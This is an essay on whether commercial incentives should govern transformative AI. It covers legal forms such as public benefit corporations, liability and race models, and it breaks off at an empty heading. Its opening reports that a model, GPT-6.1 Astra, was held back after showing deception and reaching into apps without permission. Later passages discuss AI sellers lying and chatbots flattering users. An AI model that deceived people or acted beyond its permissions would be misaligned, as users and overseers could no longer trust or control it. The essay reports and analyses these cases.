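# Whether commercial incentives should govern the development and governance of transformative AI

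## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A few private companies build the most capable AI systems. They depend on money from investors and customers, and most of them also say that they exist to benefit humanity. People disagree about whether this funding is compatible with that aim. Some think the pursuit of profit is the best method found so far for building a powerful technology and getting it to people. Others think that because the technology will affect billions of people who never bought it, truthfulness and the public's good should come before revenue. The answer affects who funds, controls and oversees the work.

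OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced a version of this dispute in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. Demand for the existing Astra model had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company temporarily stopped taking new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

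On 28 September, OpenAI held the new model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the company's explanation that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI needed to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model also showed what the company viewed as high levels of deception and would go beyond its original instructions without checking back. Customers pay for persistence because a system that keeps working when it hits an obstacle saves them time, but the same habit, taken a little further, leads the system into apps that nobody gave it permission to use.

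OpenAI may have put safety ahead of profit here, but a company interested only in long-run revenue could have made the same choice. A model that deceives its users is a poor product. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, at a time when, as Beaumont notes, technology companies faced new pressure to answer for the abuse of their models. The evidence is also limited, because the account of the tests comes from inside OpenAI and reports differ on whether the company delayed the model or dropped it.

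### Three questions

The question covers what should motivate the development of transformative AI, who should pay for it, and who should have the power to stop it. These three questions may have different answers, but people often argue as if one answer settled them all.

In the Astra case, investors and subscribers paid, and OpenAI's own managers did the stopping. Outsiders cannot see the managers' motive, and the company's public position mixes several motives. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* looks at AI development through "commercial, national, and human" lenses, and credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

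Three months earlier the same company's money had come with a different brake. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with approval of access customer by customer, as Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports. Private money had built the model, and a public authority was now trying to shape who could use it and when. (A request is a weak form of oversight, since a company can in principle refuse it. A statute would be a stronger form of the same arrangement.)

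Other mixtures are possible. A government could pay for a model and tell the agency in charge to sell access at a profit. A charity could reject profit as an aim and still take investors' money, as OpenAI did for some years. A laboratory funded by donations could answer to nobody outside its own board. So an argument that profit is a bad guide to building AI doesn't settle whether investors should fund it. Even if only investors can afford to, it doesn't follow that they should decide when to stop.

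The power to stop one company is also different from the power to stop the whole industry. OpenAI could withhold its own model but not its competitors' models. At a staff meeting that September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and Siddiqui noted that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. A company that stops alone may lose its customers to a competitor. A board can stop its own company, but only some form of coordination, public or private, can stop the others too.

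### Why the money comes from outside

Still, the answers to the three questions affect one another, because people who supply very large sums usually want a say in return. A frontier developer (an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) needs such sums for computing hardware and specialist staff before a model earns anything, and needs them again for the next model.

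OpenAI's early history is the standard illustration. In 2015, its founders pledged $1 billion to a charity that would work free of any need for financial return. According to Jones's law review essay, *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, each technical advance made the next one more expensive. It also showed outsiders how much money there was to make, and people who might have donated invested in for-profit competitors instead. By 2024, OpenAI expected to lose roughly $5 billion in a single year after paying for its services, salaries and rent, according to a financial analysis that Jones cites from the *New York Times*. That loss is five times the founders' pledge. The figure excludes several large expenses, such as paying staff in shares, and dates from two years before the Astra models.

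Few donors give on that scale, which leaves investors, customers, very rich technology companies and governments. Whether a laboratory could do useful work with much less money depends on whether it needs to be at the frontier.

### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), introduced the term in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* as a more inclusive alternative to "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". The definition leaves open what kind of system would have this effect.

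Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, a later note from the same organisation, acknowledges that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions from the literature and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, including the ones that refer to the industrial revolution, because it is unclear what would count as a comparable change. Decisions about funding and control also come years before anyone can be sure that a technology has had such an effect. The dispute is therefore about companies whose products might become transformative, and about how much weight to give that possibility.

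A *commercial incentive* is a reason to act that comes from expected revenue, market share, investment or share price. Charities have these incentives too. Jones points out that almost nobody donates the things a charity needs to operate, so it buys them at market rates. *Public benefit* means good to people in general, including those who are neither customers nor shareholders.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish *truthfulness* from *honesty*. A truthful system says only what is true, while an honest system says only what it believes. One can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, but checking honesty requires comparing it with the system's beliefs, and it is contested what "belief" means for a machine. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard partly for that reason. They also see a loophole in honesty. If training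 rewards a system for a profitable falsehood and penalises it for saying what it does not believe, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this failure "strategic delusion".

AI systems cannot be perfectly truthful, so Evans and colleagues propose that they should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Somebody has to judge which statements qualify, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the judges and use the standard for censorship or propaganda. The question of who holds power would therefore remain even if truth replaced profit as the guide.

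Their account of lying matters most for commercial incentives. They observe that an AI system that sells products might choose whichever statements seem likely to lead to a sale. If nothing in its training favours truth, some of those statements will be false but effective, because the system selects statements for their effect on buyers. They count this as lying even if no human or machine intended to deceive.

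*Misinformation* is false content, whatever the intent behind it, such as a chatbot's wrong date for a battle. *Disinformation* is false content that someone makes or spreads to influence people, such as a scandal that a campaign uses a chatbot to invent about an opponent. The automated salesman falls between the two, because it makes false claims that were selected for their influence on people, yet its owner may have asked only for more sales. It seems reasonable to count such claims as disinformation, but readers then can't infer the owner's intent from the label.

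### Five legal forms

An organisation's legal form sets out its purpose, how it handles money and who controls it. Five forms matter for AI, and the table gives the usual rules for each under American law, though founders can vary much of this.

| Form | Who appoints those in charge | To whom or what they owe duties | Who can sue over those duties | Where surplus goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Usually the sitting board | The charitable purpose | Chiefly the state attorney general | Back into the purpose |
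| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | The corporation and its shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders, or reinvestment |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless the charter gives others a vote | The corporation and its shareholders, with a duty to balance other interests | Shareholders with a large enough holding | Shareholders, the public purpose or reinvestment |
| Purpose trust | The founder at first, then whoever the trust document specifies | The stated purpose | An enforcer named in the document, or a court's appointee | The stated purpose |
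| State body | The government or legislature | The public, on terms that a statute sets | People with legal standing, by judicial review | The treasury, or the body's own budget |

A charity may make a profit, even an enormous one, and Jones gives Harvard University as the example. But it may not distribute that profit to private owners, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. Since 1998, American tax law has let charities enter joint ventures with investors, who may take a share of the profit as long as the structure keeps the charity working for the public. Hospitals that needed capital had pressed for the change, and OpenAI later relied on it.

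*An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, stresses that a charity has a "legally enforceable duty to favor the interests of the public over investors". That duty is strong, but few people can enforce it. Latsonas (2026) explains in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that donors and intended beneficiaries cannot sue to make a charity use the money as they expected. Oversight falls largely to attorneys general, who also have other responsibilities.

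Directors of an ordinary corporation have a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act in the interest of another party or for a stated purpose. Akin Gump's law firm note *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) gives the traditional version of this duty, which is that directors must maximise value for stockholders. In practice, courts give directors considerable discretion, and Jones notes that judges allowed corporations to act charitably to some extent long before tax law let charities take on investors. A board can usually defend heavy spending on safety as good for the company in the long run, but this is harder if it admits that the spending will never be profitable.

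An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. A purpose trust has a goal instead, so the trust document or a court has to name someone to enforce it. Such a trust need not run a business or receive any surplus. It can hold votes in a company, as the outside trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors does. State bodies also answer to courts, but judges mostly decide whether an agency acted within the law and leave ministers and voters to judge whether its decisions were wise.

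### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the public benefit corporation, or PBC, a type of for-profit company. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, created its version in August 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its founding certificate.

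The statute ranks none of these above the others. It also defines public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of people or interests other than stockholders as such. Artistic and literary benefits qualify, so a company can meet the definition with a purpose much narrower than benefiting the general public.

The board of a PBC might have a model like GPT-6.1 Astra that is valuable but does not meet the safety standard. If the directors withhold it, shareholders who wanted the revenue will struggle to win in court, because the law requires the board to weigh other interests. The directors are similarly protected if they release it. Either decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself make a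 director's balancing decision a conflicted one. The PBC form therefore gives some useful protection to a board that wants to withhold a model, but does very little to make an unwilling board do so.

Two provisions limit who can sue. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct, so members of the public have no claim. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together with other plaintiffs, may sue to enforce the balance. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The Delaware Code gives no reason for the restriction. A likely one is that a large company may materially affect millions of people, and the company would be unmanageable if each of them could sue.

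The listing rule matters a great deal for companies as large as AI companies. In an unlisted PBC worth $500 billion, plaintiffs would need shares worth $10 billion to sue. Once the company lists its shares, they would need only $2 million worth, or 0.0004% of the total. Many ordinary funds and some wealthy individuals could then sue, though as shareholders they would still have a financial interest in the share price.

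A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. The board chooses the standards for measuring the company's success, and the company doesn't have to publish the report or get outside certification unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

According to Latsonas, Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. Latsonas expects PBCs to benefit from the form's good reputation while continuing to put shareholders first. A lawsuit could prove this forecast wrong. Latsonas also assigns the main enforcement role to state attorneys general. That is doubtful for the balancing duty itself, because the statute applies the share threshold to "any action" to enforce that duty and mentions no exception for public officials. An attorney general has a stronger legal basis for acting where a charity holds power over the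 company, as one does at OpenAI.

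## The economic and moral arguments for and against profit as a guide

The law lets directors of a public benefit corporation weigh profit against other interests, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Economists and philosophers have argued about that for decades, mostly with steel mills, hospitals and prisons in mind. Not all of their arguments apply equally well to AI. Some depend on buyers being able to judge what they are buying, and others on the firm being able to pay for the damage it causes, but both conditions may fail for a frontier AI developer.

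### Profit within the rules

The classic case for putting shareholders first comes from the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Executives work for a company's owners and should run it as the owners wish.
2. Owners generally wish to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.
3. Executives who give up profit for a social aim spend other people's money on it. This amounts to a tax, and only a political process should impose taxes.
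4. So executives should pursue profit within the rules, and leave social aims to governments and to individuals who spend their own money.

Friedman also doubts that executives would spend the money well, since knowing how to run a company doesn't make anyone an expert on inflation. The same doubt applies to AI executives who decide, on society's behalf, how fast office jobs should disappear.

Friedman's doctrine leaves more room for companies with a mission than its reputation suggests. He accepts that owners may have an objective other than profit, such as running a hospital, and that their manager should then pursue it. People who buy shares in a public benefit corporation can read its stated purpose first, so a board that gives up revenue for that purpose isn't obviously spending anyone's money without their consent. Friedman's rules of the game also forbid "deception or fraud", which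 would cover a company that knowingly sold a deceptive chatbot.

The case for profit is weak where it claims that shareholders can support good causes with their own money. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this works only if shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. A shareholder who earns a dividend from the release of an unsafe model can't use that money to take the release back.

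The argument also depends on the government writing adequate rules in time. Friedman foresaw the complaint that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, and answered that reformers who say this have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically. This answers the complaint well when voters have considered a rule and rejected it, but poorly when legislators haven't yet understood the technology or the company has lobbied to keep the rules weak.

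### Knowledge, capital and reputation

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives a reason to doubt that officials know any better than executives how to serve society directly. Much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each hold a little, like the shipper who knows which vessels are sailing half empty. No central board could gather it all before it went out of date. Prices condense this knowledge. When a source of tin fails, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know the cause. Hayek concludes that decisions should rest with the people on the spot, guided by prices. In the case of AI, no ministry could have listed in advance all the uses customers would find for a chatbot.

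Hayek concedes, however, that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command *scientific* knowledge. Knowledge of whether a model deceives its testers is of this kind, and a few laboratories hold it. Prices also reflect only what buyers and sellers care about. A tin shortage raises every user's costs, but customers do not pay more when a model becomes more dangerous to bystanders. Hayek also defends competition as planning by many separate people, and calls monopoly a "halfway house" between that and central planning. An industry with a handful of frontier developers is partway to monopoly.

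The argument from capital is more practical. Donations don't cover the cost of frontier AI, so a safety-minded developer at the frontier needs investors, who expect a return. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an online essay, adds that charitable funding is fragile. The FTX Future Fund granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, then collapsed in 2022. A company with many investors can survive losing one.

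But investors fund whatever they expect to be profitable, whether or not it is safe. The essay quotes Kat Woods's objection that for-profits "massively distort your incentives", because customers usually want immediate improvements to their own lives and care little about the wider world. An article in The Conversation proposes public investment in areas that companies often neglect, including safety and transparency. That would fill a gap, though funding a frontier model costs much more than funding safety research.

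The profit motive may also encourage safety directly. Customers prefer products that work, and unsafe ones lead to lawsuits, fines and worried investors, so a company that wants to make money will spend on reliability. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* compares this with cybersecurity, which became a large industry once breaches became expensive. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this argument.

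Profit can be a poor guide because customers reward what they notice, and a flattering answer may sell better than a true one. In the essay's own examples, companies improved their safeguards only after public harm and legal pressure. Learning from accidents is tolerable when they are small, but it doesn't help if the first serious one ruins the company and everyone else.

### The fear of a state monopoly

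Some people defend private AI companies mainly because they fear state control of AI. A state already commands the police and the army. If it also controlled the most capable AI, nobody would be strong enough to restrain it, whereas a state can restrain a private company. Profit keeps such companies alive and independent, so on this view it protects liberty even when it guides them badly. Friedman's contrast between markets and politics supports this view, since people can decline a trade but must conform when a majority overrules them.

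A reply can draw on *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which considers a government that sells its nuclear weapons to a contractor. In an emergency, the contractor could withhold the weapons until the government paid a huge sum, or even threaten to use them against the country. A treacherous general could try the same, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, while it would have to wait for the contractor to break the contract before acting. If AI became as powerful as such weapons, a private developer could itself be the dangerous concentration of power. The fear of concentrated power is therefore a reason to have several independent developers, some of which could be charities or universities.

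### Harms that a firm does not pay for

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. Profit includes only what enters the company's accounts. If much of the harm from transformative AI would fall on outsiders, a company that maximises profit will take too many risks with it.

Economists usually answer that this calls for better rules, not a different motive. If a company must pay for the harm it does, the profit motive will lead it to find the cheapest ways to avoid harm. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, adds that treating developers this way lets the public subsidise AI openly and know the amount, if it wants to do so, whereas a company that presents itself as a public-interest body can "plead mission to dodge liability".

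Making a company pay for the harm it causes stops working when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this case. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because a court cannot collect more. Shavell concludes that such people take too little care and take up risky activities they ought to leave alone. For example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

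A hypothetical AI company is worth $1 trillion, and its next model has a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. A $30 billion precaution would halve that risk.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% risk | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss at a 0.5% risk | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Saving from the precaution | $50 billion | $5 billion |
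| Cost of the precaution | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Net result | $20 billion gain | $25 billion loss |

The firm therefore declines to take the precaution. Its managers may know the risk exactly, and the law may hold the firm liable for every dollar of harm, but its owners can lose only a tenth of the harm and so count only a tenth of the saving from the precaution. The same gap affects whether the firm builds the model at all. A project that would earn the firm $40 billion looks attractive when the expected liability is $10 billion. If nobody else gained from the project, society would be worse off even with the precaution, because the precaution and the remaining risk together cost $80 billion.

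The firm's decision also depends on the legal standard. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any harm it causes, and this firm would need to be worth more than $6 trillion before the precaution paid for itself. Under a *negligence* rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so the precaution removes all expected liability and pays for itself above $3 trillion. A $1 trillion firm would decline the precaution under either rule. The lower threshold under negligence matches Shavell's general finding that negligence rules induce proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does.

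Some economists have found conditions under which firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause take too much care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can happen when precautions make an accident less likely, but not when they only make it less severe. The hypothetical precaution does make the accident less likely, and the firm has slightly more reason to take it because it can't lose in court what it has already spent on safety. But this only raises the firm's saving from $5 billion to $5.15 billion, which is too little to change the outcome.

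Compulsory insurance would do more to encourage safety. The fair premium would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion if the firm took the $30 billion precaution, so taking it would save the firm money. But the insurer would need to be able to pay $10 trillion and to check the firm's precautions. Shavell shows that fully insured parties have no reason to take care if their insurer cannot observe it.

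A better reply in defense of profit is that nonprofits have the same problem. A charity with $5 billion in assets has even less to lose in court than the trillion-dollar firm. It will take the precaution only if its managers care about the harm itself and it has the $30 billion to pay for it. Some shareholders might also want the precaution. A pension fund that owns shares in every large company would lose money on its other holdings in a $10 trillion disaster.

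### Benefits that a firm does not collect

Externalities can be good as well as bad. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated the share of the value of post-war innovation that went to innovators. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the pro-market blog Cafe Hayek, gives his estimate as 2.2% and concludes that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives Nordhaus's figure as around 3%.

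Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in AI. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American adults whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would need $124.50. Across 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to a benefit of $172 billion a year, compared with an estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for such tools in 2025.

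Answers varied widely around the average, since half of users would stop for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The revenue figure excludes business customers. The survey also relies on hypothetical choices and does not subtract harms to users or others. Someone with an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot would demand a high price to give it up, just as someone who gets useful work out of it would.

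Nordhaus estimates that innovators collect 2% or 3% of the value they create. Defenders of profit can fairly say that, at that rate, even enormous AI fortunes would be small compared with what the public receives. Critics can reply that such a small share is a weak signal of what is worth creating, and that profit will favour products a company can charge for over safety research that any competitor can copy. The estimate is also an average over an economy's innovations, so it doesn't measure how much harm a particular technology might do.

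In the invented example, a firm that collects 2.2% of a model's benefits and bears 10% of its possible harm might be too reluctant to build it. Nottingham describes a school of thought that opposes expensive liability for AI companies on similar grounds, because they do not capture all the value they provide. But unless the precaution causes a long delay, the benefits arrive with or without it, so the firm still compares $30 billion with $5 billion. Uncollected benefits may justify helping a company to build, but not letting it build carelessly.

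### Quality that nobody can write into a contract

A profit-seeking supplier may deliver something worse than the buyer wanted without breaching the contract. Hart and colleagues modeled this, with prisons as the main case. In their model, a manager can cut costs in ways that lower quality, for example by hiring cheaper guards. The contract cannot specify quality fully, so these cuts do not violate it.

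For society, the best point for the manager to stop cutting costs is when the savings from one more unit of effort, minus the damage, equal the cost of that effort. If each unit of effort costs 1, this happens when *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*, where *c′(e)* is the savings from one more unit and *b′(e)* is the damage. A private contractor keeps the savings and ignores the damage, so the contractor goes too far, stopping only when *c′(e) = 1*. A public employee needs the government's approval for each change, so the two sides consider the damage when they bargain. But the employee gets at most half of any gain, and less if the government can easily find a replacement, so they make too little effort both to cut costs and to improve quality.

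Private supply is always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues favour private rubbish collection, where cost-cutting does little damage, and private weapons production, where contracts can set performance tests and innovation is very important. They lean against private prisons, especially maximum-security ones.

Invention matters enormously in AI, as it does in weapons, which favours private developers. Yet a duty to test a model "adequately" is as hard to define as a duty to treat prisoners well, and a developer could cut testers and shorten tests without breaching it. Hart and colleagues note that one can treat any regulation as an incomplete contract, so public rules would not remove this difficulty.

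Their own answer to this problem is competition. If buyers can judge quality and switch suppliers, a company that cuts corners has to accept a lower price. They expect this to work for schools and much less well for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so their ability to judge quality is closer to that of patients.

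The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits exist because people often can't judge what they are paying for, a problem he called *contract failure*. Donors to famine relief can't see whether the food arrives, and families can't watch a nursing home all day. A for-profit company in that position could cheat its customers and pass the gains to its owners. Nonprofits can't make such payouts, so their managers have less reason to cheat and their customers have more reason to trust them. If AI users can't judge what they get, this argument implies that they should prefer a nonprofit developer.

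Hansmann's followers may have stretched the theory. Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, applied it to services that a third party pays for, public goods and complex personal services. But Hansmann also stressed, in reply to a critic, that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits that sell services than for those that live on donations, so the theory would apply less strongly to a nonprofit that sold chatbot subscriptions. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. *Agents Without Principals* warns that without shareholders demanding profits, a nonprofit may slide into waste, or divert money to activities that its patrons wouldn't pay for if they could see them; the waste could cost more than the profits would have.

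### Goods that a market may spoil

The objections so far concern markets that work badly, but two philosophers also object to some markets that work well. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people properly value different goods in different ways, and that markets suit only some of them. Sellers respond to what customers want without asking whether they have good reasons for wanting it, and dissatisfied customers leave instead of arguing. This is fine for selling shoes but a poor way to run a friendship or a democracy, where people owe one another reasons and a hearing. Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), adds that payment can change the thing paid for. When some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late because they treated the fine as a fee for extra care.

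If companionship, advice and public knowledge keep their full value only when the provider cares about the person or the truth, a company that provides them through AI to earn revenue will tend to degrade them, even if every customer is satisfied.

In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that whatever people may do for free, they may also do for pay, and that the usual objections to markets concern how a market is run rather than what is sold. Most patients, for example, trust doctors who charge for advice. But doctors also have professional duties that forbid some profitable advice, so the example supports selling AI advice under similar duties better than it supports selling it on any terms buyers will accept. Anderson's worry also hardly applies to a model that a company buys to write software.

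### People who never agreed to the risk

Friedman justifies the market by unanimity, since everyone who takes part in a trade agrees to it. Defenders of profit have trouble applying this argument to frontier AI. A developer's customers agree to its terms and its investors accept the risk to their money, but a serious accident could also kill or impoverish people who did neither. If it is wrong to expose people to grave danger for private gain without their agreement, the consent of customers and investors cannot make it acceptable to develop a system that could cause such an accident.

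Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would forbid too much. Every driver endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to it, and nobody could build an airport if each person under the flight path had a veto. Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), suggests a more workable test, under which people may expose others to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits those exposed. Driving arguably passes, because most people gain from roads and the law binds every driver. AI might pass too if its benefits spread as widely as Nordhaus's estimate suggests, but someone with the authority to speak for the public would have to decide that the risk was fair. A charity that built the same model would need the same authorisation as a company.

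### Seeking profit without exploiting market failures

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath takes a position between Friedman and Friedman's critics. Heath argues that firms should be allowed to seek profit because competition between them tends to use resources efficiently. This justification doesn't apply when a firm profits from a market failure, for example by leaving its costs to bystanders or exploiting customers' ignorance. He concludes that firms may compete hard on price and quality, but should not exploit market failures, even where the law allows it, or lobby against rules that would correct them.

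Friedman already excluded fraud, and Heath in effect extends the exclusion to legal practices that resemble it. An AI company that followed Heath could charge whatever customers would pay for a better model, but it could not make the model more addictive in ways users fail to notice. In the invented example, it should also buy the $30 billion precaution, since refusing would save it money only because most of the loss would fall on others.

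It would then have $30 billion less than a rival that refused. Heath's rule also leaves each company to judge its own market failures, where its judgement is least reliable. Economists raise a more technical objection from the theory of the second best, which holds that when a market has several failures, correcting one does not always make the outcome more efficient. For example, a cautious developer that slows down may lose its customers to a reckless one.

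### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this last worry mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

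A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. Winning is worth *s × e* more to the team than seeing an equally careful rival win. But the team also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability *1/n*. The expected gain equals the expected loss when *se/μ = 1/n*, so each team chooses *s = μ/(en)*, or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Safety falls with more rivals or more enmity, and rises with *μ* because skill then decides the race and cutting corners helps little.

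Armstrong and colleagues solve two more cases, in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

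In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak knows it must cut precautions to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Extra rivals usually raise the risk, but they can lower it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

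The model contains no prices, shareholders or revenue. It has one winner and one finish line, and it treats safety only as a handicap, although customers pay for some kinds of safety. Profit can raise enmity, since a company that cares only about its own earnings loses nearly everything if a rival takes the whole market. But a charity that trusts nobody else with powerful AI also has high enmity. Unlike the trillion-dollar firm in the invented example, the model's teams may suffer the full disaster themselves and still gamble.

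Armstrong and colleagues intend the model for other technology races as well, and suggest building trust "between nations and groups" to lower enmity. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so five companies with an enmity of 0.4 would choose the same safety level as two hostile states with an enmity of 1. Governments that took over AI development might therefore reduce the number of racers without reducing the danger. The model could understate the danger of a race between states, because it excludes enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. A government at war might have that preference, but a company that only wants money would have no reason to.

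## An experiment: models trained to win customers, votes and attention

The race model leaves out customers, but the case for profit depends on them. A company that wants customers' money will try to supply accurate answers if they pay more for them, but it will supply whatever sells if they can't tell which answers are accurate.

### When buyers cannot check

A *credence good* is one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. A car owner who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car runs, but not whether it needed the gearbox. Many chatbot answers are credence goods. Users will soon find out whether a chatbot was right about why a computer program crashes, but they may never know whether it was right about a supplement protecting the heart.

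Suppose a false claim adds $2 to a seller's profit on each sale, and each buyer who discovers the truth costs the seller $20 in lost business. The claim is profitable as long as fewer than one buyer in ten finds out. More generally, lying is profitable when *g > qL*, where *g* is the gain per sale, *q* the chance that the buyer finds out, and *L* the resulting loss. For a credence good, *q* is close to zero, so competition does little to stop the lie and may encourage it, because an honest seller earns $2 less per sale than rivals that lie.

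One remedy economists have studied is liability, which obliges the seller to solve the buyer's problem. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated this with language models as both experts and customers. Under liability, every customer chose to consult an expert and had their problem solved, but the experts always overcharged unless the researchers gave them a dislike of unequal outcomes.

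As a remedy, Evans and colleagues propose holding AI systems' statements to a standard against negligent falsehoods. Institutions would test the systems before release and again once they are in use, and developers would train them explicitly for truthfulness. In the example, this raises *q*, because a body with the time and expertise to check claims does so for users who can't. The remedy would work better for false statements than for omissions, because a sales pitch that leaves out a product's bad reviews may contain nothing false.

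### Reputation and rival sources

Defenders of markets can point to the news business, which sells something most readers can't verify and still gets a great deal right. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* summarises a study by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro that found media bias depends on readers' prior beliefs, the feedback they get after the event, and competition. A newspaper that wants people to trust it next year has a reason to be accurate today, and a rival may expose its mistakes. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* adds that the skilled reporters and editors companies hire to get scoops also make their coverage more accurate.

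A newspaper may tell readers what they already believe in order to protect its reputation for accuracy. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a claim is true and thinks the newspaper is equally likely to be good (always right) or bad (right half the time). If the newspaper reports that the claim is true, the reader's confidence that it is good rises from 50% to 64%. If it reports that the claim is false, that confidence falls to 17%, even if the report is correct. Feedback reverses this drop. If the reader later learns that the claim was false, confidence in the newspaper rises to 67%.

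Reputation should therefore do much more to keep a chatbot honest about tomorrow's weather than about whether a user's marriage is worth saving. Competition may help more than it does in news, since users can ask a second chatbot in seconds. But it corrects distortions that come from sellers better than distortions that customers want. Newspapers often slant towards their readers' politics because readers like it, and chatbots can flatter users for the same reason.

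### How the experiment worked

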